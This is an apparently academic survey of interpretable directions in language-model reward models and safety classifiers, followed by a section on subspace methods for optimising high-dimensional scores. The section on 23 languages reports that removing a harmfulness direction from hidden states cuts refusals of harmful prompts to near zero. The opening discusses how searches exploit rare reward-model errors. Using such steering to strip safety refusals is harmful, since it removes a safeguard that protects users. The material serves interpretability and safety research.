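The bound, the test error and the resampling check are all averages over the reference distribution, so a very large error on a rare input can have little effect on them. Suppose the running example's reward model adds 10 points whenever a response contains a certain phrase, which happens in one response in 10,000. A reduced model that ignores the phrase would be wrong by 10 points on those responses. This would add only 0.01 to the mean squared error, less than 0.2 per cent of the variance, and a test set of 1,000 responses would probably contain no example of the phrase. But a search for the highest score would very likely end at responses that contain it.

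By Chebyshev's inequality, a mean squared error of 0.5 means that at most 2 per cent of responses have an error above 5 points, but optimisation can select those responses. Even mild optimisation, such as drawing 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest score, can multiply the mean squared error by as much as 16. In the running example, this raises the upper limit on the mean squared error from 0.5 to 8, which is more than the variance of the score. No limit is guaranteed for a search that moves to inputs outside the reference distribution. If the reduced model is to guide a search, the analyst should at least report its error separately for the highest-scoring 1 per cent of the test set, and check the full model's score for every input that the search proposes.

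## Directions found in language-model reward models and safety classifiers

No published study appears to have computed the gradient matrix C of a modern language-model reward model and tested how well a few of its eigenvectors summarise the score. Such a study would need to use an early or middle layer, because most reward models have only one influential direction at the final hidden state, and the developer can read it off the last layer's weights. Researchers have instead taken directions from the variance of the data, from labels, or from a dictionary of features that a second network learned. Nearly all of this work reduces the dimension of hidden states, and most of it measures how well a few directions predict human preferences or harm labels, not how well they reproduce an existing model's score.

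### Principal components of preference differences

Luo and colleagues built Decomposed Reward Models by applying PCA to the differences z between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses in 550,000 comparisons. Each eigenvector wᵢ of the covariance matrix Σ = E[zzᵀ] serves as a separate reward model, or head, which gives a response with hidden state h the score wᵢ·h. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters has 2,048 heads, and a Llama model with 8 billion has 4,096. Luo and colleagues used the 100 heads with the largest variance.

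The preference labels influence these directions less than their construction suggests. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so without centring, randomly relabelling the pairs would give the same components. The paper's derivation assumes centring, in which case the labels affect the components only through the mean difference, which centring subtracts. The labels may still matter indirectly, because two of the three base networks were already reward models, and preference training probably spreads hidden states out along the direction that determines the score.

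This would explain why the first component does so well by itself. With the Llama model, it reached 86.9 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 86.2 per cent for a head trained on the same data. On RPR, a benchmark of more personal preferences, it scored 83.9 per cent and the trained head scored 85.3.

Other components seem to specialise. With Gemma, one reached 79.8 per cent on RPR's user-friendliness category, compared with 50.6 for the trained head. But it was chosen as the best of 100 heads on the same test examples, and the smallest categories have little more than 80 examples. If 100 heads guessed at random on 80 examples, the best would score about 64 per cent on average, so selection accounts for part of the gain.

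A fairer test combines the heads. Given a few labelled comparisons of the kind a user cares about (5 per category for RPR, 15 for RewardBench), Luo and colleagues compute the average Bradley–Terry loss Lᵢ of each head and give it the weight

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / (exp(−L₁) + … + exp(−L₁₀₀)).

| Base model and benchmark | Trained single head | Random heads, better of two kinds | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
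| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 2B, RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Llama 8B, RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |

The trained head makes no use of the extra comparisons, whereas the random heads do. For Gemma on RPR, random heads supply 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained, so most of that improvement comes from seeing labelled examples of the category. The principal components still win in every row. They also win with an ordinary instruction-tuned model in place of a reward model, scoring 83.0 on RewardBench and 79.6 on RPR, against 75.9 and 74.6 for the trained head. (The paper puts these gains over the trained head at 7.8 and 26 per cent, but those figures match the comparison with random heads. The right ones are 9.4 and 6.7.)

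A weighted sum of heads is one vector, k₁w₁ + … + k₁₀₀w₁₀₀, so each adapted reward model is still a ridge function. The 100 components describe how reward models for different purposes might differ, but any one score depends on only a single linear combination of the hidden state's coordinates.

### A shared reward and personal deviations

Another group of methods learns the directions from labels, using datasets that record who made each judgement. Bose and colleagues introduced LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, in 2025. It gives user u the reward

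r_u(x, y) = h(x, y)ᵀ V w_u,

where h(x, y) is the hidden state for prompt x and response y, the K columns of V are directions that all users share, and w_u holds the user's K weights. LoRe requires these weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. With K = 1 everyone must therefore have the same reward, and for any K nobody can dislike what a column rewards.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, drop this restriction and split the weights into a population part and a personal part:

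w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

Training fits V, w̄ and every δ_u together by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus penalties on the lengths of Vw̄ and Vδ_u. Because the personal terms δ_u are separate from w̄, setting them all to zero shows what they contributed.

Reward Basis Decomposition and LoRe were both fitted to the judgements of 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, using hidden states of 4,096 numbers each from a Skywork reward model. The Skywork model's own head correctly predicted 64.0 per cent of held-out judgements. Averaged over K from 5 to 20, Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67.0 per cent correctly and LoRe about 60.8 per cent. LoRe had memorised its training pairs, with 99.5 per cent accuracy on them.

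Setting the personal terms to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the whole gain came from the single direction Vw̄ for every K. For 60 people outside the training set, the population direction was right 66.6 per cent of the time. Fitting a personal term to five of each person's judgements lowered accuracy to 65.4 per cent, and fitting it to 50 gave 66.1 per cent.

A null result like this can mean that people's differences do not follow stable directions in the hidden state, or that the method is too weak to find them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on invented users with known, conflicting preferences, where a shared direction scored 52 per cent and directions fitted to each user scored 91 per cent. They also planted a preference, with opposite signs for two groups of users, in real response pairs from PRISM, a dataset of judgements from 75 countries, and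 accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. However, the planted signal was strong, at half the length of a typical difference between two responses. If such a difference were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, its component along any given direction would be about 1/64 of its length, and the planted preference would be about 32 times larger than that component. The method could therefore have missed weak personal preferences.

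A formatting error inflated LoRe's earlier published results. The released code passed the preferred response to the model as plain text and the rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. Every column of V converged on the direction that encoded this difference, so the learned directions reflected punctuation rather than the content of the responses. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed the code, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the base reward model.

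### Different vectors, similar scores

The population direction Vw̄ is almost perpendicular to the Skywork model's own weight vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.05 on Community Alignment and 0.01 on PRISM. Yet the two directions' scores correlate at 0.75 and 0.63, respectively.

This is possible because hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. For two directions a and b, the correlation between the scores a·h and b·h is

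aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the vectors being scored. Suppose there are two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are exactly perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 99/101, or 0.98, because both mostly follow the first coordinate.

The same effect makes a fitted direction hard to estimate precisely. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 users into halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two vectors was only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92, and each predicted the other half's judgements about as well as that half's own direction did. The data determine the score on typical responses much better than they determine the vector. The vector's components along coordinates that hardly vary have almost no effect on the fit, so they can take nearly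 any value. A search that pushes the hidden state far along such a coordinate would get very different scores from the two halves' models.

The cosine between two directions a and b can differ from the correlation between their scores. Multiplying both directions by Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the input covariance, makes the two quantities equal. The gradient matrix needs the same weighting when inputs are correlated.

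Even a direction's accuracy may not carry over to another population. On Community Alignment's held-out pairs, the direction fitted to PRISM was right 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for the original Skywork head and 70.5 per cent for the direction fitted to Community Alignment itself.

### Sparse features in place of a few dense directions

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a small number of active features, chosen from a dictionary much larger than the hidden state itself. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model on top of one. Their model, SARM, cuts a language model at its middle layer, discards the later layers and computes

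z = TopK(W(h − b)), r = w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M,

where TopK sets all but the K largest entries to zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has M = 65,536 features, of which K = 192 are active for any one response. The dictionary comes from reconstructing general text, without preference labels. The labels enter afterwards, when training fits the weights wᵢ and adjusts the layers below the autoencoder.

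SARM gives a short list of reasons for each individual score, but its sparsity does not imply that the reward is low-dimensional. While the set of active features stays the same, r is linear in h, and its gradient is the sum of wᵢ times the i-th row of W over the active features. A different text activates a different set and so has a different gradient. Across many texts, the gradients could span all 4,096 dimensions, in which case C would have no small active subspace.

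The 4.3-billion-parameter version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size and 72.5 for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the sparse features help. But they did not compare SARM with a model cut at the same layer, trained on the same data and fitted with an ordinary linear head, so its gain over other reward models could come from the training recipe.

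The autoencoder requires modest extra compute, about 40 hours on a consumer graphics card on top of the reward model's 40 hours on a data-centre card. The choice of layer affects the score more than the size of the dictionary does. With a smaller Llama model, a cut at layer 14 of 28 scored 62.5 and one at layer 7 scored 36.2, while dictionaries from 8 to 32 times the size of the hidden state scored within 1.4 points of each other.

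*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder differently, in a design closer to a reduced model. It starts from a published autoencoder and counts how often each feature is active for preferred and for rejected responses. It keeps the 128 features that lean most towards preferred responses and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in hidden-state space, and a small neural network computes a response's score from the hidden state's dot products with these 256 directions. The score therefore depends on 256 linear combinations of the hidden state's coordinates, selected using the preference labels.

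The paper also tests other inputs to the same kind of network. For layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the percentages of held-out preferences predicted correctly were:

| Input to the network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with 256 chosen directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
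| Autoencoder activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Reducing the hidden state to 256 chosen directions lowers the score by at most 0.3 points. Using random directions instead lowers it by 1.7 to 2.9 points, which is a small drop given that they are chosen without the labels. Preference information in this layer must therefore be spread so widely that almost any few hundred directions capture most of it, so a good score from 256 directions is weak evidence that those directions are special.

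Liu and colleagues argue that the chosen directions help when the reward model filters new training data generated by a language model. Language models aligned on the filtered data scored 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 on the three datasets, compared with 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 when the filter used the full hidden state. On a test set of 1,000 examples, a score near 79 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these differences could be noise. The reduction in trained parameters is clearer, since SparseRM trains less than 1 per cent as many as a conventional reward model. However, SparseRM works only where somebody has already trained an autoencoder for the right layer, which limited the choice to three layers for Gemma-2-9B.

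### Harmfulness across 23 languages

Safety classifiers usually begin with a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) asked whether a direction learned in widely used languages still works in languages with little training data. The three language models they studied refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9 per cent in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

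The direction from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time. But scores shifted from one language to the next, and harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so a threshold set on English or German missed many of them.

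To improve on a single direction, Aziz and colleagues compute one direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, take the top ten singular vectors of the set and fit a logistic regression on those ten coordinates. They describe the result as a rank-10 subspace. Ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, so the singular value decomposition discards nothing. If the columns of B are the singular vectors, a holds the fitted weights and c is the intercept, the score is a·(Bᵀh) + c = (Ba)·h + c. The rank-10 classifier is therefore a linear probe with a single direction, which must lie in the span of the ten language directions.

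The two methods are therefore two ways of choosing a single direction, and the evidence on which is better is mixed. The paper reports that the subspace classified better on the dataset that supplied the training examples. On two other benchmarks, MultiJail and IndoSafety, the plain direction with one calibration example worked best for Qwen and Gemma. Gemma's best classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. Llama's subspace classifier improved from 0.653 to 0.765 on MultiJail and from 0.560 to 0.713 on IndoSafety, apparently once it had a calibration example.

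The classifier can also control the language model. If the classifier flags a prompt as harmful, the program adds the original single direction to the hidden state during generation; otherwise, it removes that direction. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| Language model | No intervention | Calibrated on high-resource languages only | With 32 more examples per class from the target language |
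|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Llama got worse until it had examples from the target language, which fits the shift in scores between languages. The remaining failures also differ by model. The classifier had missed 94 per cent of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, but only 32 per cent of those that Qwen still answered. In Qwen's other cases, the classifier was right and the program added the direction, but the model complied anyway, so a direction can detect harm well without being enough to change the model's response.

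These interventions come closer to measuring sensitivity than anything in the reward-model studies. Removing the direction at the right layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15 per cent in the other two models. But the interventions test one large change along a direction chosen from labels, whereas C would rank all directions by the effect of small changes.

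### Where nonlinear probes help

A linear probe adds up evidence, so it cannot represent a case in which two features matter only together. A request might mention explosives and ask for instructions, for example, where either alone would be harmless. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such interactions with a polynomial,

s = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5, r runs from 1 to 64, and h is a prompt's hidden state averaged over its tokens. The score depends on at most 257 combinations of the coordinates, one for the linear term and 64 for each higher power. Training starts from a finished linear probe and adds one power at a time while holding the earlier terms fixed.

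They trained on WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 labelled texts, many of them written to evade detection. The validation figures come from a random fifth of the training set, and the test figures from the dataset's separate test set. All are F1 scores in per cent.

| Language model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
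| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

On the test set, the polynomial probe scores between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. A neural-network probe did slightly worse than the polynomial for all four models, and for Qwen slightly worse than the linear probe too. Linear and nonlinear probes both score 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, so the choice between them matters far less than how well the training data match the test data. Qwen's gain of 1.85 points from the polynomial on validation data almost disappears on the test set, which suggests that the extra terms partly fit peculiarities of the training set.

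Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains, up to 10 per cent, for particular categories of harm on some models. The recursive feature machine detectors had a similarly uneven advantage over linear probes, clear on one task and small or negative on others. Oldfield and colleagues propose a sensible cascade that computes the higher powers only when the linear score is close to the boundary. With suitable thresholds, the cascade performed as well as the full polynomial and needed little more computation than the linear probe.

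The polynomial can also be broken down exactly by pairs of coordinates, but this explains little. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, the raw score was 18.11, and the two most influential pairs the paper singles out contributed 0.005 each.

### How a direction gets its name

All these methods return vectors, which still need to be described in words. A common approach is to look at the texts with the highest values on each vector. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the passages that activated each SARM feature and asked it to describe what they had in common. Some descriptions are convincing, such as the one for a feature with a negative weight that responds to advice on fraud and hacking. Others fit their examples loosely. A sentence about code reusability appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", and the examples for "ethical considerations" include an offer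 to answer any further questions. GPT-4o also rated how consistent each pattern was, but it used the same passages it had used to write the description. A stronger test would check whether the description predicts which new passages activate the feature.

Multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and left scores on the rest of the benchmark nearly unchanged. This is a good test, but the rest of the benchmark combined unsafe responses to the same prompts with everything unrelated to safety, so a rise in the scores of those unsafe responses would be hard to see in the pooled distribution.

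Researchers can also name components after benchmark categories. Luo and colleagues match components to the categories where they perform best, but with Gemma the same component ranks first for both user-friendliness and humour. They acknowledge that they did not examine the thousands of heads individually.

Directions can also be named using pairs of texts that a language model writes to differ in one quality, such as confidence or fluency. The direction for that quality is the average difference between the hidden states of the two versions. Eldagla and colleagues compared their population direction with eleven such concept directions and found that seven had a cosine larger than chance would explain. That threshold is low, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.03. The best match, confidence, had a cosine of 0.077, which accounts for 0.6 per cent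 of the population direction's squared length, so the name "confidence" would describe very little of it.

A concept's direction depends on which language model wrote the example pairs. When two models wrote pairs from identical prompts, their directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.67, although the two halves of each model's pairs gave nearly the same direction. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so a reward direction that seems to favour repetition when measured with one model's examples could seem to penalise it when measured with the other's. Concepts with different names can also have nearly the same direction, as with "safety" and "values", which had a cosine of 0.98.

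Controlled rewrites test a direction's name more directly because they measure the score itself. The analyst asks a language model to make a response more confident, for example, without changing anything else, and records how the score changes. However, the rewriting model tends to introduce its own typical length, formatting and vocabulary, and the LoRe error shows how easily a preference model picks up such traces. One precaution is to rewrite the response twice, first to add the quality and then to remove it, and to compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

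Reward models with labelled outputs need the same scrutiny. ArmoRM has 19 heads, each named after the rating it was trained to predict, such as helpfulness or verbosity. A head can predict its ratings well without measuring the quality it is named after. For example, if raters tend to give the same responses high marks for helpfulness and correctness, a head could predict correctness ratings by measuring helpfulness. One way to test the names is to rewrite responses to change each of the 19 qualities separately, then record how every head's score changes. If the names are accurate, changing a quality should mainly affect the score of the head named after it. None of the studies above runs this test on ArmoRM, so the names are better read as a record of the training data than as established descriptions of what the heads measure.

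### Ranking every token

According to Eldagla and colleagues, Christian and colleagues treated ten openly available reward models as black boxes and scored every token in the vocabulary, without using gradients or naming directions. For a given prompt, the analyst submits each token as the whole response and sorts the scores. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens requires 128,000 evaluations per prompt, and the search is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token response.

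An exhaustive ranking avoids two of the problems with directions. Every input is a real token, so the analysis doesn't involve interpreting points in hidden-state space that no text produces. Rankings can also be compared between reward models, at least for the tokens they share, whereas a cosine between the hidden states of two different networks is meaningless because their coordinates are unrelated.

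An analyst can also use the scores of all 128,000 tokens to test a reduced model, which predicts the score from a few directions. The analyst compares the predictions with the actual scores and looks at the largest errors, including those among the top-ranked tokens, where an average over ordinary responses is least informative. If a direction is supposed to represent harmlessness, the tokens at its two ends should fit that label.

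The method is limited to single-token responses. Few people answer a prompt this way, so preference data contain little evidence about such responses, and a model's ranking of them may not carry over to full paragraphs. There are already about 16 billion two-token responses, so testing every response of normal length isn't practical and an analyst has to search selectively.

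## Searching for high-scoring inputs within a few directions

Varying the input along only a few directions is one way to search for high-scoring responses without testing them all. With 20 values per direction, a complete grid takes 400 evaluations for two directions and 3.2 million for five.

Restricting the search saves less when the analyst has the model's weights. One backward pass gives the slope along every coordinate, so each uphill step takes about as much computation in 4,096 dimensions as in two. Restricting the search helps most when the analyst can only submit inputs and read scores, when each score takes a long time to compute, or when the score has many separate peaks and uphill steps stop at the nearest one.

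### The procedure

1. Choose a base point x₀, such as the average input or the hidden state of an existing response, and k directions w₁, …, w_k, such as the leading eigenvectors of the gradient matrix C.
2. Write each candidate as x = x₀ + y₁w₁ + … + y_kw_k and set limits on the coordinates y.
3. Compute the full model's score at a sample of values of y, or fit a reduced model g(y).
4. Find the y with the highest score.
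5. Turn that y into a valid input.
6. Compute the full model's score for this input, because a reduced model with a small average error can still be far off at the highest scores.

A grid is enough in step 4 when there are only one or two directions. Bayesian optimisation is a common choice when there are more. It fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores seen so far, then evaluates the input with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. The standard version works poorly beyond about 15 to 20 variables, so researchers often combine it with dimension reduction.

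### Many inputs share the same coordinates

Fixing k combinations of D coordinates leaves D − k dimensions free, so step 5 has many possible answers. In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃², we keep only the blend of relevance and length, t = (2x₁ + x₂)/√5. At t = 4, a response scores 8.94 if its tone x₃ is 0 and 10.94 if its tone is 2. The average over all tones is 9.44.

The formula in step 2 leaves the inactive coordinates at their base values. This minimises the change to the input but can produce a very unusual input if the coordinates are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the score is x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)², and the analyst keeps only x₁. Moving from the average input to x₁ = 3 gives (3, 0), which scores 12. But when x₁ is 3, x₂ averages 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so 0 is six standard deviations away. Inputs with x₁ = 3 score only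 3.28 on average.

If the base point is the mean and the inputs are normal with covariance Σ, the average input with the required coordinates is

x₀ + ΣW(WᵀΣW)⁻¹y,

where the columns of W are the retained directions. In the example this gives (3, 2.7), which scores 3.09.

### Points that match no text

For token embeddings, step 5 usually has no exact answer. There are finitely many texts of a given length, and each is a point in a space with a million dimensions. A randomly chosen plane through one of these points has probability zero of passing through another.

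One repair is to replace the vector at each position with the nearest token's vector. Suppose every token is at least one unit away from all the others. A step of length 11, spread evenly over 512 positions, moves each position by 0.49, so every position rounds back to its original token and the text doesn't change. A longer step changes tokens, but rounding then moves the point off the plane. The resulting text may have quite different retained coordinates and may also be gibberish.

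Hidden states have a similar problem because not every vector is the hidden state of some text. An analyst can generate many responses, compute their hidden states and keep the response whose retained coordinates are closest to the target. This always gives a real text, but the search can find only what the language model is likely to write. It also saves little when the hidden state comes from a late layer, because running the remaining layers to get the full score takes little extra computation.

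### What limits on each coordinate do

Suppose each feature in the running example has to stay between −2 and 2. If the analyst starts at the average response and moves along the blend, relevance reaches its limit at (2, 1, 0), where the score is 5. The analyst can stop there or clip, holding relevance at 2 while length keeps rising. Clipping raises the score to 6 at (2, 2, 0), but the path leaves the retained direction, and the slope of the score against t drops abruptly from 2.24 to 0.45 where clipping begins. Neither option reaches the best score within the limits, which is 8 at (2, 2, 2) or (2, 2, −2).

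### Random subspaces

Drawing a subspace at random requires the least computation. Wang, Hutter and colleagues (2013) proposed an algorithm that does this, REMBO, in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*. They assume that the score is exactly a ridge function, meaning that it depends only on the input's projection onto an unknown subspace of low dimension d, called the effective dimension.

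Let A be a matrix with D rows and k columns whose entries are independent standard normal variables, with k ≥ d. Their theorem is that, with probability 1, for every input x there is a y such that f(Ay) = f(x). So if the score has a maximum, the random subspace contains an input that reaches it.

To see why, let the columns of Φ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the unknown subspace. The score of x depends only on the d numbers c = Φᵀx, and the score of Ay depends only on ΦᵀAy. The two scores are therefore equal if y solves ΦᵀAy = c, which is d equations in k unknowns. The entries of ΦᵀA are again independent standard normal numbers. Any d columns of ΦᵀA form a square matrix whose determinant is a polynomial in these entries, and this determinant is nonzero with probability one. ΦᵀA then has rank d, so the equations have a solution for every c.

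The theorem puts no limit on the size of Ay. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the one that matters is typically about 1/64, so a search along the random direction has to go about 64 times as far for the same gain. The extra distance doesn't matter if the score is exactly constant in every other direction and inputs can be arbitrarily large. But a hidden state 64 times as far from the average is unlikely to resemble one that a text produces.

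REMBO clips each coordinate to between −1 and 1. If the score depends on only d of the original coordinates, clipping leaves the optimum intact, because it changes only coordinates that the score ignores. Wang and colleagues prove that in this case, with probability at least 1 − ε, some y of length at most d/ε reaches the optimum. For d = 2 and a probability of 95 per cent, this limit is 40. They searched a much smaller region, with each coordinate of y between −√k and √k, and accepted that the search would sometimes fail.

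In one experiment, they hid a two-variable test function among 25 coordinates and allowed 500 evaluations. With k = 2, the search region did not contain the optimum in 13 of 50 runs. Dividing the evaluations among four independent random subspaces cut the average shortfall from 0.74 to 0.0001. REMBO did just as well with a billion coordinates because the function ignores the added coordinates, so they don't change any evaluated score. When they tuned a classifier with 14 parameters that all seemed to matter, ordinary Bayesian optimisation could do better than REMBO.

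### Why random embeddings often disappoint

Later studies found that REMBO can perform poorly even on functions with a true low-dimensional subspace. *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Letham, Calandra and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of this to clipping. With more than two search directions, nearly every point in REMBO's search region maps to an input outside the limits. For example, with three directions and 100 coordinates, a typical y has length 1.7. Each input coordinate then has a 44 per cent chance of staying within its limits, and the chance that all 100 do is about 10⁻³⁶. REMBO therefore evaluates mostly clipped inputs. Clipping makes the score vary faster in some parts of the search region than in others, whereas a standard Gaussian process assumes that it varies similarly everywhere.

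Standard Gaussian processes have trouble even with unclipped points because they give each search coordinate its own length scale, whereas moving along one random direction changes all relevant features at once. Letham and colleagues instead measure distance as (y − y′)ᵀΓ(y − y′), where the symmetric matrix Γ has k(k + 1)/2 numbers to estimate. They tested this model on a six-variable function embedded in 100 coordinates, using 100 unclipped training points. It predicted 50 test points accurately, while the standard model did no better than predicting the average.

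A third difficulty is that a random subspace may contain no optimum once the coordinates have limits. HeSBO, an alternative to REMBO, avoids clipping by making every original coordinate a copy of one search coordinate, with a random sign. Two relevant features that copy the same search coordinate cannot vary separately. With six relevant features and 12 search coordinates, HeSBO's subspace has a 22 per cent chance of containing an optimum.

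Letham and colleagues' own method, ALEBO, searches only within the input limits, so it needs no clipping. It also uses the new distance and searches more directions than the effective dimension. When six of 100 features are relevant, the chance that its subspace contains an optimum is almost zero with six directions, about 50 per cent with 12 and almost 100 per cent with 20.

ALEBO had the best average results on three benchmark functions that have a true linear subspace. On a 72-parameter walking controller for a simulated six-legged robot, it did better than the other linear embeddings but worse than CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that does not model the score. Letham and colleagues suggest that this is because the score can jump when a small change makes the robot fall.

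### When the effective dimension is unknown

A random embedding needs at least as many directions as the effective dimension, which nobody knows in advance. *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (Qian, Shu and colleagues, 2026) starts with five directions and adds more when progress stalls. The method draws one large random matrix and uses its first k columns, so each subspace contains the previous one. Appending zeros to an earlier point y gives the same input, so the program can reuse every score it has already computed.

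With a budget of 500 evaluations, the program enlarges the subspace after 20 to 41 evaluations without improvement, waiting longer as the subspace grows. The first two enlargements add seven directions each. Each later enlargement adds between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many directions as the one before it, depending on how much that one helped.

Qian and colleagues report the best results on almost all their tasks, which include functions of up to 10,000 variables and a molecule-design problem. However, the program can't detect when the number of directions exceeds the effective dimension, so it may keep adding directions up to its cap of 100.

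Their theory bounds the gap between the best score found and the true optimum by the sum of an approximation error and an optimisation error. In an example with 1,000 evaluations and subspaces that grow evenly to 20 dimensions, they estimate that growing the subspace makes the optimisation error about 100 times smaller. Leaving out constants, though, the optimisation error term is about 300,000 for the growing subspaces and 20 million for a fixed one, while the approximation error is below 2. Both bounds are too loose to guarantee anything useful, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

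### Learned subspaces and the risk of fixing one too early

An analyst can instead learn the directions from gradients or scores, then hold them fixed. Learned directions can capture much more of the variation in the score than random ones, but without gradients there may be too few scores to learn them. Letham and colleagues note that fitting k directions in D coordinates together with a Gaussian process means estimating D × k numbers. For two directions and 4,096 coordinates, that is 8,192 numbers, far more than the few hundred evaluations in a typical search.

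A fixed subspace can also become outdated as the search moves. At a neutral tone, the gradient in the running example is (2, 1, 0), which the blend direction captures fully. At a tone of 3, the gradient is (2, 1, 3), and the blend captures only 5/14 of its squared length, or 36 per cent. A search confined to the blend cannot detect this change, because all its evaluations have the same tone. In *From Complexity to Simplicity*, Choromanski, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) warn that an optimiser can become trapped in this way.

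A simple precaution is to evaluate a few inputs outside the subspace, each a realistic step away from the best point found so far. At a neutral tone, the slope along tone is zero, so the full gradient would not show that tone matters, but a step of one standard deviation in tone raises the score by 0.5.

### Subspaces that move with the search

Over a short enough distance, a smooth score is close to linear, so one direction can describe it well locally even if no small subspace works everywhere. Gross and Parks (2021), in *Optimization by moving ridge functions*, build an algorithm on this idea. They use a trust region, a ball around the current best input in which they rely on a reduced model, and repeat these steps:

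1. From evaluations in the ball, estimate a few directions and fit a quadratic function of the coordinates along them.
2. Find the best point of this reduced model inside the ball.
3. Evaluate the full score there and divide the actual improvement by the predicted one.
4. Accept the point if the ratio is high enough, and enlarge or shrink the ball according to the ratio.
5. Update the directions as the ball moves.

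Restricting the quadratic to a few directions saves many evaluations. Fitting one in all D coordinates takes (D + 1)(D + 2)/2 evaluations, or 8.4 million for 4,096 coordinates, while a quadratic in two known directions takes six.

The directions can come from a fitted model's gradient matrix. For inputs with mean zero and covariance I, the quadratic c + b·x + ½xᵀAx has gradient matrix C = bbᵀ + A², where A is now a symmetric matrix of coefficients. (Gross and Parks print ⅔A², which doesn't match the covariance they assume.) This formula gives the exact gradient matrix in the running example, where b is (2, 1, 0) and A's only nonzero entry is a 1 for tone. A linear fit needs only D + 1 evaluations, but it finds just the direction b, so it misses tone.

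Gross and Parks report that their algorithm compared favourably with other derivative-free methods, including on functions with no known global subspace. However, the ratio in step 3 compares the reduced model with the full learned score, so it protects against errors in the reduced model but not against errors in the score itself.

Choromanski and colleagues combine a moving subspace with an evolution strategy. At the current point θ, an evolution strategy scores pairs of nearby points, θ + σg and θ − σg, where g is a random direction and σ sets the step size. It estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the score by multiplying each g by half the difference between the pair's scores, dividing by σ, and averaging the results. Evolution strategies usually need about as many random directions per step as θ has coordinates.

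ASEBO reduces the number of random directions it needs by keeping a running average of the outer products of its gradient estimates, with gradually less weight on older estimates. This average is a gradient matrix for the inputs along the search path. ASEBO selects enough of the matrix's top eigenvectors to cover a chosen share of the sum of its eigenvalues, then draws only as many random directions as it selected eigenvectors.

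ASEBO draws some of its random directions from outside the current subspace. If they all came from inside it, every gradient estimate would also lie in it, and the running average could never gain a new direction. ASEBO adjusts the share of outside draws by comparing how strongly the score changes inside and outside the subspace.

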